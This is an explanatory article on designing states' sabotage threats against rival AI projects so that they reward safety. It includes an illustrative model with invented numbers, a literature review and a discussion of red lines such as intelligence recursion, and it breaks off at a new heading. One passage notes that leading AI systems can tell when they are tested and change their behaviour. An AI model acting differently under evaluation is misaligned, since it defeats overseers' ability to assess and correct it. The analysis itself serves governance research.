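# Designing Coercive Threats Against AI Projects So That They Reward Safety

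## Sabotage threats against AI projects and what could trigger them

A sabotage threat against an artificial intelligence (AI) project is a warning by one state that it will damage or disrupt another's work on advanced AI unless that work stops or changes. Security writers began discussing the idea seriously in 2025, asking what a great power would do if it saw a rival nearing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

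Most of the debate has been about whether states would make sabotage threats and could carry them out. What would trigger an attack has had less attention, though it may matter more for safety. A state can make a progress-triggered threat, which is to attack if a rival's AI is, or is about to become, too capable. Or it can make a safety-conditional threat, which is to attack only if the rival works unsafely or refuses to let anyone check its safety. A progress-triggered threat may lead a project to hurry and drop safety work, whereas a project under a safety-conditional threat can, at least in principle, protect itself by being careful.

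### The vocabulary of coercion

Coercion means getting another party to act, or not to act, by threatening harm that it can avoid by complying. The coercer makes the threat and the target receives it. The trigger is the observable conduct that will lead to the harm.

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from starting something, while compellence, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make someone act. A building inspector uses deterrence when he threatens to fine a builder for pouring concrete in a hard frost, and compellence when he threatens a fine unless the builder puts up guard rails by Monday. Compellence is usually harder because the person threatened has to give in visibly and by a deadline.

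The harm can work through punishment or denial. A fine punishes the builder, who can still pour the concrete but will pay more than it is worth. Padlocking the site is denial because it prevents the builder from pouring at all.

Sabotage of an AI project is mostly denial, since wrecking a data centre removes the means of building what the target wanted. Targets can use denial too. In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a threatened state could harden its data centres until an attack looked unlikely to succeed, which would make the threat no longer credible.

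A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying would leave the target better off than refusing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, objected to AI sabotage threats because a state that halts its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack. This objection is strongest when the demand is to stop. If the demand is to continue safely and allow inspections, a target that complies keeps most of what it wanted. Rehman and colleagues do not draw that inference, but it is the main theoretical reason to be interested in safety-conditional threats.

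### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known sabotage proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The name is modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by means ranging from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

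Hendrycks and colleagues describe two reasons a state might attack a rival's AI project: the rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. Good safety work can reduce the fear of lost control, but it does little about the fear of domination and may even increase it, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner is more useful for dominating others.

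MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a pre-emptive attack. In their September 2025 reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Because the attack is pre-emptive, MAIM depends heavily on what triggers it. A missile launch is a discrete, unmistakable event, but AI progresses in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state could approach superintelligence without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

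Critics have also asked whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Delaney (2025), reviewing the MAIM literature in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, finds that the original paper contains both a prediction that great powers will behave this way and a case for making the resulting stand-off more stable. The choice of trigger belongs mainly to the recommendation, because a state that is going to make threats anyway can still choose what triggers them.

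### Four possible triggers

A coercer could tie its threat to any of four things. The unsafe conduct in the table is illustrative. Nobody has tested these threats on real projects, so the right-hand column is inferred from the logic of coercion.

| Trigger | Example | How the target avoids attack | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | A training run passes a set amount of computing | Stop, slow down or hide | No reward: careful and careless projects fare alike |
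| Method of development | AI systems do all the research on their successors | Use another method | Rewards avoiding one known danger |
| Unsafe conduct | The project skips agreed tests | Work safely | Rewards safety, if the coercer can see the conduct |
| Refusal of verification | The project bars inspectors | Let them in | Rewards openness, and safety only if findings have consequences |

**Capability level.** A rival could threaten to sabotage any project that reaches a set capability level, however safe the project is. Extra safety work would then slow the target without making sabotage less likely. The threshold is also hard to state. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves dismiss "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the board) as too vacuous to shape a rival's expectations.

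Computing power gives a clearer threshold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that bans any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate used about four times the upper limit. But a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time. On the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, so after three years a run at the legal limit would achieve as much as one 27 times as large today. They accept that their limits stop careful developers along with careless ones, because in their view nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely. A capability trigger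 can therefore reduce the danger, if it stops the work, without giving any project a reason to be careful.

A threat could also be triggered by a project's method of development. The leading candidate is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as the most likely way for one state to become dominant, and also as a likely way to lose control, since human oversight would be minimal. A threat against recursion leaves the target free to advance by other means, so a project that values its survival has some reason to choose a less risky method. But the threat rewards only avoiding recursion. A project that did so would escape sabotage even if it was reckless in everything else, while one that attempted recursion would face the same threat however careful it was.

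The boundary is also still unclear. Delaney calls recursion a fuzzy and continuous line, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already, given how much engineering AI coding agents now do. The speed of recursion is disputed too. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has argued that it could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, inspection could support an earlier line.

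**Unsafe conduct.** Only this trigger directly rewards a project for being careful, but safety is hard to observe. Rendall and colleagues note that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate, and that leading systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A coercer would therefore struggle to justify a claim about how safe a rival's AI was. Claims about what the rival's staff did or failed to do might be easier to support.

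A project's **refusal of verification** could trigger sabotage. Verification means using inspectors, instruments or records to check that a project does what it has declared. Refusal is much easier to observe than unsafe work because inspectors know when they have been denied access. But a project that admits inspectors can still be dangerous. If the coercer promises to spare any project that admits them, whatever they find, the threat secures only information, so it has to cover unsafe conduct as well.

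All four triggers can be vague, but a threat with a vague trigger can still deter. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laws use words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. The effect of vagueness probably depends on the trigger, though. If a project doesn't know how much carelessness would provoke an attack, it can take extra care to leave a safety margin. When the uncertainty is about how much capability would provoke one, the project can slow down, but it can also try to finish before the coercer decides whether to attack.

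### The closest existing proposals

Published work already contains parts of a safety-conditional threat. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of sabotage gives states "leverage to demand" inspection of a rival's work. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying threats to especially risky development paths, so that a state determined to race would at least use safer methods. They also come close to proposing a refusal trigger. They say that if a rival hardens its data centres and dismisses requests for transparency even after milder escalations, other states could take this as confirmation of hostile intent and consider stronger measures. However, their central concern remains dominance, and they do not propose a clear promise that rivals will leave a careful project alone.

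The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI has the most elaborate procedures. Any party may request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the governing council agrees by consensus, the host country must open the site within 24 hours, though no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Enforcement normally starts with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, with force as the last step. A state that uses force must publish its conditions for stopping, and must stop once the dangerous work has stopped. Oddly, refusing an inspection does not directly license force, although the council could still recommend force after finding a violation. The larger difference is that a state complies by halting its progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, so a project cannot earn permission to continue by proving that it works safely.

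Eric Drexler's essay *Coercive Cooperation* offers a rationale for threats that reward safety, more than a mechanism for making them. It argues for using strategic pressure to overcome obstacles to an arrangement that benefits both sides, rather than to extract concessions. A threat conditional on safety fits that description if the target really would be better off complying. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States, as a potential target, might lower the risk of preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten others. Showing restraint in this way addresses the fear of domination, which safety inspections do little to reduce.

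Nobody appears to have published a fuller proposal that threatens sabotage if a project acts unsafely or refuses verification, promises to spare projects that comply, and lets them prove compliance through inspection. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world in which mutual threats of sabotage keep AI progress slow, and they also call thinking about this scenario "nascent". They rate the risk of war in that world as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate.

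### Whether states would make or carry out such threats

In the literature up to October 2026, there is no record of a government publicly threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, whether over its progress or its safety. This is only weak evidence that no government has done so, since writers on AI strategy do not track every official statement and a private warning would leave no public trace. The American planning that is public focuses on deterring sabotage rather than threatening it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, lists the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in US policy, and the strategy it describes would threaten sanctions and other penalties to protect American AI from theft and sabotage.

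Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not work. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and neither would readily go to war over what looks like harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

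Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has put numbers on the question. The argument takes the case in which the United States leads and China threatens, and it has three premises:

1. China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. Given that, China will take sabotage actions that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
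3. Given both, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (about 60%).

These probabilities multiply to about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that sabotage dynamics will slow AI development by six months or more. The estimate is one author's judgment, not the result of a model or a survey. Lowering or raising the probability of every premise by ten percentage points changes it to 15% or 39%. The second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the first two premises alone imply a 42% chance of one. The 25% is therefore better read as the chance that sabotage delays American AI and that the US government then gives way.

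Whether the third premise holds may depend on what would trigger the sabotage. Delaney worries that "submitting" to a rival's threats would make an American government look weak at home, and suggests that it could instead say it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns. That would be easier to say if the rival had demanded only safe work and inspection.

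## How a threat against progress can make a project rush

A project threatened with sabotage because of its progress can avoid it by stopping or by finishing before the rival acts. If it tries to finish first, each month spent on safety work adds to the risk of sabotage. A team that had planned to test a powerful system for six months before using it would have to consider whether its data centre would still be running by then.

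### The exposure model

The exposure model puts rough numbers on this pressure. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Suppose a project needs D months of capability work and can add s months of safety work before it finishes. Let h be the monthly hazard rate of a rival sabotaging or overtaking the project. If h is constant, the project's chance of lasting t months is e^(-ht), so with h = 0.02 that chance shrinks by about 2% each month.

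A project that finishes may still cause a serious accident. With no safety work the risk of one is r. Safety work shrinks that risk at a steady rate, k, so after s months it is r·e^(-ks). Let a safe finish be worth 1 to the project and anything else 0. The expected payoff is then the chance of finishing multiplied by the chance that the finished system is safe:

e^(-h(D+s)) · (1 - r·e^(-ks))

Another month of safety work lowers the first part and raises the second. The project does best by adding months until the proportional gain from one more equals the proportional loss, which is h:

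k·r·e^(-ks) / (1 - r·e^(-ks)) = h

Solving for s gives the best amount of safety work:

s = (1/k) · ln(r(k+h)/h)

At that point the accident risk on finishing is h/(k+h). (If the formula gives a negative s, the project does no safety work.) The length of the capability work, D, drops out because those months are equally dangerous however much safety work the project does. The final accident risk does not depend on r either, because a project that starts out more dangerous does more safety work and stops at the same level of risk. That level depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk, k, relative to the project's risk of being stopped each month, h.

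Suppose a project has 12 months of capability work left, an accident risk of 50% without safety work, and k = 0.2, so each month of safety work removes about 18% of the remaining risk. Rivals who might overtake it create a hazard of 0.02 a month. A coercer's threat to sabotage the project because of its progress then adds 0.05 a month.

| | Rivals only | Sabotage threat, same safety work | Sabotage threat, project adjusts | One-off 50% chance of sabotage |
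|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of safety work | 8.5 | 8.5 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| Accident risk on finishing | 9% | 9% | 26% | 9% |
| Chance of finishing | 66% | 24% | 34% | 33% |
| Overall chance of causing an accident | 6.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Chance of a safe finish | 60% | 22% | 25% | 30% |

If the project ignored the threat and kept to its plan, sabotage would make an accident less likely, because the project would seldom finish. But the project can do better by cutting its safety work from 8.5 months to 3.3. That raises its chance of a safe finish by only about four percentage points, and it makes an accident four times as likely as it would have been under the old plan. The chance of an accident is then higher than if nobody had made a threat, even though the project finishes about half as often.

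In the model, raising the sabotage hazard increases the overall chance of an accident until the project's chance of finishing falls to about 37%. Beyond that point the overall chance falls, because stopping more projects outweighs making each one more careless. The threat in the example is just past this peak. To bring the overall chance back to the original 6.0%, the coercer would have to raise the hazard to about 0.14 a month. Only one project in seven would then finish, after less than three weeks of safety work. A threat against progress can therefore prevent accidents if it is strong enough to stop nearly everyone, but a moderate one can be worse than none.

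### What the result depends on

The project rushes because the danger of sabotage builds up month by month. Suppose instead that the coercer decides only once, at a moment the project cannot avoid, and attacks with 50% probability. This halves the payoff for every s, so the best s remains 8.5 months. As the last column of the table shows, the project then finishes about as often as the one that rushed, but its overall chance of causing an accident is 3.0% instead of 8.9%.

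Which version is more realistic depends on the trigger. A coercer that waits for one unmistakable event and then decides resembles the one-off case. Wildeford and Delaney's point that AI advances in small steps favours the monthly version. A coercer might also need time to find a weakness, and a project that finished early would give it fewer chances, which favours the monthly version too.

The effect of the threat also depends on whether the coercer can tell safety work from capability work. If it attacked only while the project was becoming more capable, a pause for testing would bring no extra risk of attack, and the project would again choose 8.5 months. But from outside, a team testing a nearly finished system may look much like a team getting ready to use it.

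The model treats safety work as something that takes calendar time at the end. Some of it could be done earlier, before the threat takes effect, with no extra loss to the project. But some safety research needs the more capable systems, either to study or to help with the work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that haste hurts this kind of research because, if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with the systems at each level of capability before the next ones replace them.

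Valuing every failure at 0 is harsh, since a project that loses a data centre may recover and one that comes second may still do well. If being sabotaged or overtaken is worth 0.5, an accident becomes relatively worse and the project takes more care, doing 12 months of safety work without the threat and 6.8 with it. In each case, the accident risk on finishing is half what it was when every failure was worth 0. But the threat still removes the same five months of safety work, and it raises the overall chance of an accident from 2.8% to 3.5%.

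These calculations leave out accidents caused by the rival. If someone else finishes whenever the project fails, with an accident risk of 10%, the threat raises the total chance of an accident from 9.4% to 15.5%. If a successful attack instead persuaded the coercer to stop its own work, so that a rival finished only after overtaking the project, the total with the threat would be 10.8%. The threat could lower the total chance of an accident if the rival used the time gained by sabotage to make its own system much safer.

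Finally, D is fixed in the model, but a real project could also shorten its capability work by spending more or by moving safety staff onto it, much as some nuclear programmes sped up after they were attacked.

### Published models of racing and safety

The idea that competition can reduce safety is older than any proposal to sabotage AI projects. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much they dislike a rival's success. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

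When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity. If µ = 1, two fully hostile teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. It would be 80% with five such teams, and zero with two teams and half the enmity. If the two fully hostile teams know their capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

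This model leaves out sabotage, and it also leaves out time because safety worsens a team's position in the race without delaying it. The basic warning is still the same as in the exposure model. A team skimps on safety when doing so improves its chance of reaching the finish and when falling short seems nearly as bad as an accident. A sabotage threat could strengthen both motives by penalising delay and increasing hostility.

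Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that a constant risk of human extinction acts like a discount rate. People who may not be around next year give next year's benefits less weight, so a greater threat of extinction gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. The exposure model applies this logic to a single project. Safety work is useful only if the project survives to finish, and each month of work under the sabotage threat makes that less likely.

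Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures a similar pressure in a calibrated model of three competing labs. The labs are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and the model's chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on research, it would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. These are scenario figures rather than forecasts, and the 75% is an input taken from an earlier worked example.

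Gan's central concept is the "hurdle", the reduction in catastrophe hazard that would make a lab accept one more month of delay. The exposure model's h is such a hurdle, and the sabotage threat raises it from 2% to 7% a month. Racing labs in Gan's baseline have a hurdle of 8.3% a month, nearly all of it due to competition for commercial leadership. Ordinary impatience contributes little because the model discounts the future by only 0.25% a month. A sabotage hazard would act like additional impatience, and a hazard of 5% a month would be twenty times Gan's discount rate.

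Gan also identifies a case in which delay does not help. A powerful system can be dangerous merely by existing, so a slower project may be exposed to that danger for longer. If most of the risk were of this kind and extra months brought little new safety knowledge, hurrying would do less harm than in the exposure model and might even reduce the risk.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that once a race is under way, fear of an accident would not restrain a project that is under pressure to hurry. An AI catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower alike, so waiting does not protect a state from a rival's mistake. The harm therefore counts equally against deploying first and against waiting, and it cancels out of the comparison however large it is. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether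 to race at all and can settle on restraint if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful answer for two firms that can change speed at any moment. In their model, a safety threshold rises steadily, and the firms risk disaster only when the leader's capability is above it. The further above it the leader is, the higher the risk can climb. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning) of the kind they mainly study. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) are both equilibria. If it is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

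Danger therefore does not always make racers hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger shrinks while a firm pauses and eventually disappears as safety catches up. A sabotage hazard that depends only on capability continues throughout the pause. The exposure model produces a rush because its hazard depends only on capability. A threat that faded as safety work accumulated would have a different effect.

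Sabotage might also change the number of competitors, and models differ on the effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety towards speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. If so, removing a competitor could make the others more cautious. But in an earlier contest model by Polborn (2025), the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless.

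People may not respond to risk as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk. Their unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition, not with the level of risk or their own attitude to it. Laboratory players are in a very different position from the leaders of a national AI project, but if those leaders behave similarly, a small act of sabotage that leaves them behind could lead them to cut more corners than a larger threat made while they are still ahead.

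### The case that mutual deterrence slows everyone

Supporters of deterrence expect threats to slow projects down. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a way to discourage destabilising AI projects, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that mutual deterrence brings a "reciprocal slow down". They reason that a state has little to gain by pushing ahead if it expects rivals to wreck its most advanced project, and that its rivals are in the same position. Everyone then has more time to improve safety techniques and negotiate. Barnett and Scher describe states policing themselves for the same reason, so the threat might work without anyone carrying it out.

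The exposure model cannot produce this result, because it does not let the project halt. Suppose the project can halt, and that halting is worth 0.40, where a safe finish is worth 1. Without the sabotage threat, going ahead is worth 0.60, so the project continues. With the threat, going ahead is worth 0.25, so the project halts and causes no accident. The threat here stops any project that values halting between 0.25 and 0.60. A project that values halting at less than 0.25 continues and rushes.

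Both predictions can therefore be right, for different projects. Much depends on what a state would have left if it halted. Rehman and colleagues' objection that halting would hurt a state about as much as an attack is a serious problem here. If a sabotaged project would end up no worse off than one that halted, it loses nothing by trying, apart from the risk of an accident, which it can reduce with enough safety work. The threat would then give the project a reason to hurry and none to stop.

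Halting is worth more to a state when its rival halts too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does the same. They also show that trust can easily fail, since a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI might build it anyway if it thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will otherwise get there first. UChicago Harris (2026), summarizing work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports that a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down as well. A threat of sabotage does not by itself provide that commitment, since the state making it may still be racing.

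*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would choose to pause. It assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and no risk from pausing. If the states think losing control of AI would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less, they race, and they are most tempted to cut corners on safety when they are nearly tied. This is a problem for mutual deterrence because sabotage that sets back the leader tends to narrow the gap.

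Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence would slow AI development only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. A state that expects this has a reason to keep a smaller, hidden project going. They add that deterrence works only if leaders believe their rivals would attack, and that misjudgments could lead to war. On balance, they are unsure whether deterrence would reduce the risk from AI that does not act as its developers intend.

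The timing of the threat may matter most. Barnett and Scher argue that deterrence works only if states can detect and respond to dangerous work within a rival's breakout time, the time the rival needs to secretly exceed the permitted level of capability. In the exposure model, if halting were worth 0.4, a project with 12 months of capability work left would halt. A project with only two months left would go ahead, because doing so under the same threat is still worth 0.51. It would cut its safety work to 3.3 months, as before, but would be far more likely to finish, and its overall chance of causing an accident would rise from 7.4% to 18%.

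## Making the threat depend on unsafe conduct

In RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected to MAIM on the grounds that halting an AI project hurts a state about as much as being attacked. Anyone designing a safety-conditional threat has to answer this objection.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a state that refuses to halt, because such a state has to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. They also doubt that a state would continue regardless of the consequences as sabotage escalated. Neither argument shows that a state would lose less by halting than by being attacked.

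A safety condition answers the objection because a project that complies can continue and only finishes later. Delaney describes a version of MAIM like this, in which both powers keep advancing slowly and safely while the threat stays in place.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it, and that delay seems too small a penalty when the prize is world dominance. A safety condition also helps with this problem, because the threat then only has to outweigh what the project gains by skipping safety work, which may be quite little, rather than the whole prize.

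### The exposure model with a safety standard

In the exposure model, the project again has 12 months of capability work left and a 50% accident risk if it does no safety work. Rivals again create a hazard of 0.02 a month. The coercer now adds its sabotage hazard of 0.05 a month only if the project does less than 12 months of safety work.

A project that complies takes 24 months in all and faces only the hazard from rivals. Its chance of a safe finish is

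e^(-0.02 × 24) · (1 - 0.5·e^(-0.2 × 12)) = 0.62 × 0.955 = 0.59

A project that defies the threat has a 0.25 chance at best, the same as under a progress-triggered threat. With no threat, its chance would be 0.60. Complying therefore lowers its chance by about one percentage point, while defying lowers it by at least 35.

| | No threat | Progress-triggered threat | 12-month safety standard | 24-month safety standard |
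|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months of safety work | 8.5 | 3.3 | 12 | 24 |
| Accident risk on finishing | 9% | 26% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Chance of finishing | 66% | 34% | 62% | 49% |
| Overall chance of causing an accident | 6.0% | 8.9% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a safe finish | 60% | 25% | 59% | 48% |

The project gives up little by complying because it already wanted to do a good deal of safety work. Near the amount it prefers, another month of work reduces the accident risk almost enough to offset the extra exposure to rivals. The project loses more as the standard moves further from that amount, which is why it loses 12 points under a 24-month standard.

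If a rival with a 10% accident risk finishes whenever the project fails, the 12-month standard cuts the total chance of an accident from 9.4% to 6.6%, while the progress-triggered threat raises it to 15.5%.

The safety condition also works late in a project, when a progress-triggered threat does the most harm. With only two months of capability work left, complying is worth 0.72 and defying 0.51, so the project complies. Its overall chance of causing an accident is then 3.4%, compared with 7.4% without a threat and 18% under a progress-triggered one.

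So far the coercer has always known who was breaking the standard. Suppose instead that it identifies a violator only some of the time, so that the violator's sabotage hazard is 0.05 multiplied by the chance of being identified. Complying is still the better choice if that chance is above about 2% under the 12-month standard, or above about 22% under the 24-month standard. The second threshold is higher because the project has more to gain by cheating.

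Weak sabotage can be enough for the same reason. If the coercer always identified violators, attacks that each delayed them by only a month would just about make the 12-month standard worth obeying. For the 24-month standard, each attack would have to delay them by about 13 months. So even if Abecassis is right that sabotage only delays projects, it could still enforce a modest safety standard.

The coercer has to identify violators more often if it sometimes mistakes careful projects for violators. If it makes that mistake with 10% of compliant projects, it has to identify about 14% of real violators under the 12-month standard. A threat that fell equally on careful and careless projects would be a progress-triggered threat.

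The coercer also has to recognise a careful project before its safety work is complete. Suppose the coercer spared only projects that had already done their 12 months of safety work. A project that left this work until last would face the sabotage hazard throughout, so complying would be worth only 0.18 and the project would do better to rush. If it did the safety work first, complying would be worth 0.32, which is better than defying but much worse than 0.59. The trigger therefore has to be conduct that shows early, such as falling behind an agreed schedule of tests.

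### What accident law suggests about the standard

In accident law, a negligence rule makes people pay for the harm they cause only if they took less care than the law requires, while strict liability makes them pay however careful they were. *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, a 1980 article by the economist Steven Shavell, showed that either rule can lead people to take the right amount of care when only the person causing the harm can prevent it. Negligence does this because meeting the standard ends the person's liability, and strict liability does it because the person bears the whole cost of any accident.

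A safety-conditional threat resembles a negligence rule, except that the penalty can come before anyone is hurt. A strict-liability threat would instead penalise any project that caused an accident. In the exposure model, a penalty as large as the value of a safe finish would also lead the project to do 12 months of safety work, and the coercer would never have to observe how careful it was. But the worst AI accidents might leave nobody able to impose the penalty, and a project that had lost control of its AI might have nothing left for a penalty to take away. For catastrophic risks, a coercer therefore has to base the penalty on conduct.

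The same calculation can help set the standard. Twelve months is the right amount of safety work if an accident would harm outsiders about as much as a safe finish would benefit the project. For 24 months to be right, the harm would have to be about 21 times as large.

Shavell also found a weakness in negligence rules. People who take due care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they do too much of the risky activity. A careful driver, for example, has no reason to consider the remaining danger to others when deciding how far to drive. Likewise, a safety-conditional threat makes each AI project more careful but does not limit the number of projects. If five compliant projects all finished, each with a 4.5% accident risk, the chance of at least one accident would be about 21%. A progress-triggered threat that persuaded some of them to halt would reduce the risk that comes from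 having many projects.

A coercer could easily misjudge the standard, since nobody knows how much safety work is enough. Requiring less than 8.5 months of safety work would have no effect, because the project would do that much anyway. If the coercer required more, the project would do only what was required.

Asking for far too much is worse. If violators were certain to be identified, the project would obey any standard up to about 56 months, but above that it would stop complying and do only 3.3 months. When detection is poor, the project stops complying at a lower standard. If the coercer identified only 22% of violators and demanded 30 months, the project would do 6.6 months, less than it would have done with no threat, and its accident risk on finishing would be 13% instead of 9%. A coercer unsure how well it can identify violators should therefore ask for less than it would like.

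### What could count as unsafe conduct

A model can make a threat depend on "months of safety work", but a real threat must depend on conduct that outsiders can recognise. Abecassis lists three conditions for a usable red line: the target cannot do the dangerous thing without crossing it, the coercer can monitor it, and both sides can understand it. It also matters whether a project would cross the line in one step or gradually, and how easily it could pretend not to have crossed it.

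#### Intelligence recursion

Intelligence recursion, the line Hendrycks and Khoja propose, may be less sharp than it sounds, because evidence from inside one leading company suggests that AI research is becoming autonomous gradually.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how much coding agents were speeding up the company's own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

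OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures do not measure ability alone. The figures still show no single month in which research became autonomous, and any such date would depend on the task and the measure. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of its human researchers' work. A rival that went by output might decide that agents already did most of the research, while one that went by unaided success would say they still needed a lot of help.

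Recursion is also hard to see from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Abecassis adds that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a company that only wanted a better programming model would probably get one that was better at AI research too. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of self-improvement. These would help a coercer, but they would come from the projects under threat.

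If the line were drawn early, the target would lose a lot by complying. In a hypothetical survey in OpenAI's report, the median researcher would rather have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff than lose the agents. A threat that banned today's agents would bring back much of the RAND objection, because a compliant project would lose a large part of what it was trying to protect.

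It might be better to base the line on human control. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, notes that the self-improvement threshold is not dangerous by itself, and that researchers fear it when combined with a lack of human control. Scribner also cites an OpenAI employee's statement that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, similarly asks which arrangements of people and AI systems call for stronger safeguards.

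A coercer could, for example, threaten any project that lets an AI system start training its successor before a person has approved the design. Approval is a single event that leaves a record, so it gives a sharper threshold than recursion, which happens more gradually. But approval is also easy to fake, since a tired employee who approves 200 designs a day would meet the requirement.

#### Missing safety evaluations

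A project could agree to run certain tests before each stage of development, such as testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks before giving staff access to it. Each test is either run or not, and a project that ran one can usually prove it. Outsiders would still need to see the records, since a project that publishes no results may have run the tests privately.

The weakness of this trigger is that a test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Abecassis points out that further training or better software tools can make a model considerably more capable after its initial training, and that developers cannot fully foresee how much more capable it will become. A project could pass every test in March and have a much more dangerous system by June. The agreement would have to require new tests after each major change, and the parties would again face some of the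 difficulty of deciding what counts as major.

#### Ignored warning signs

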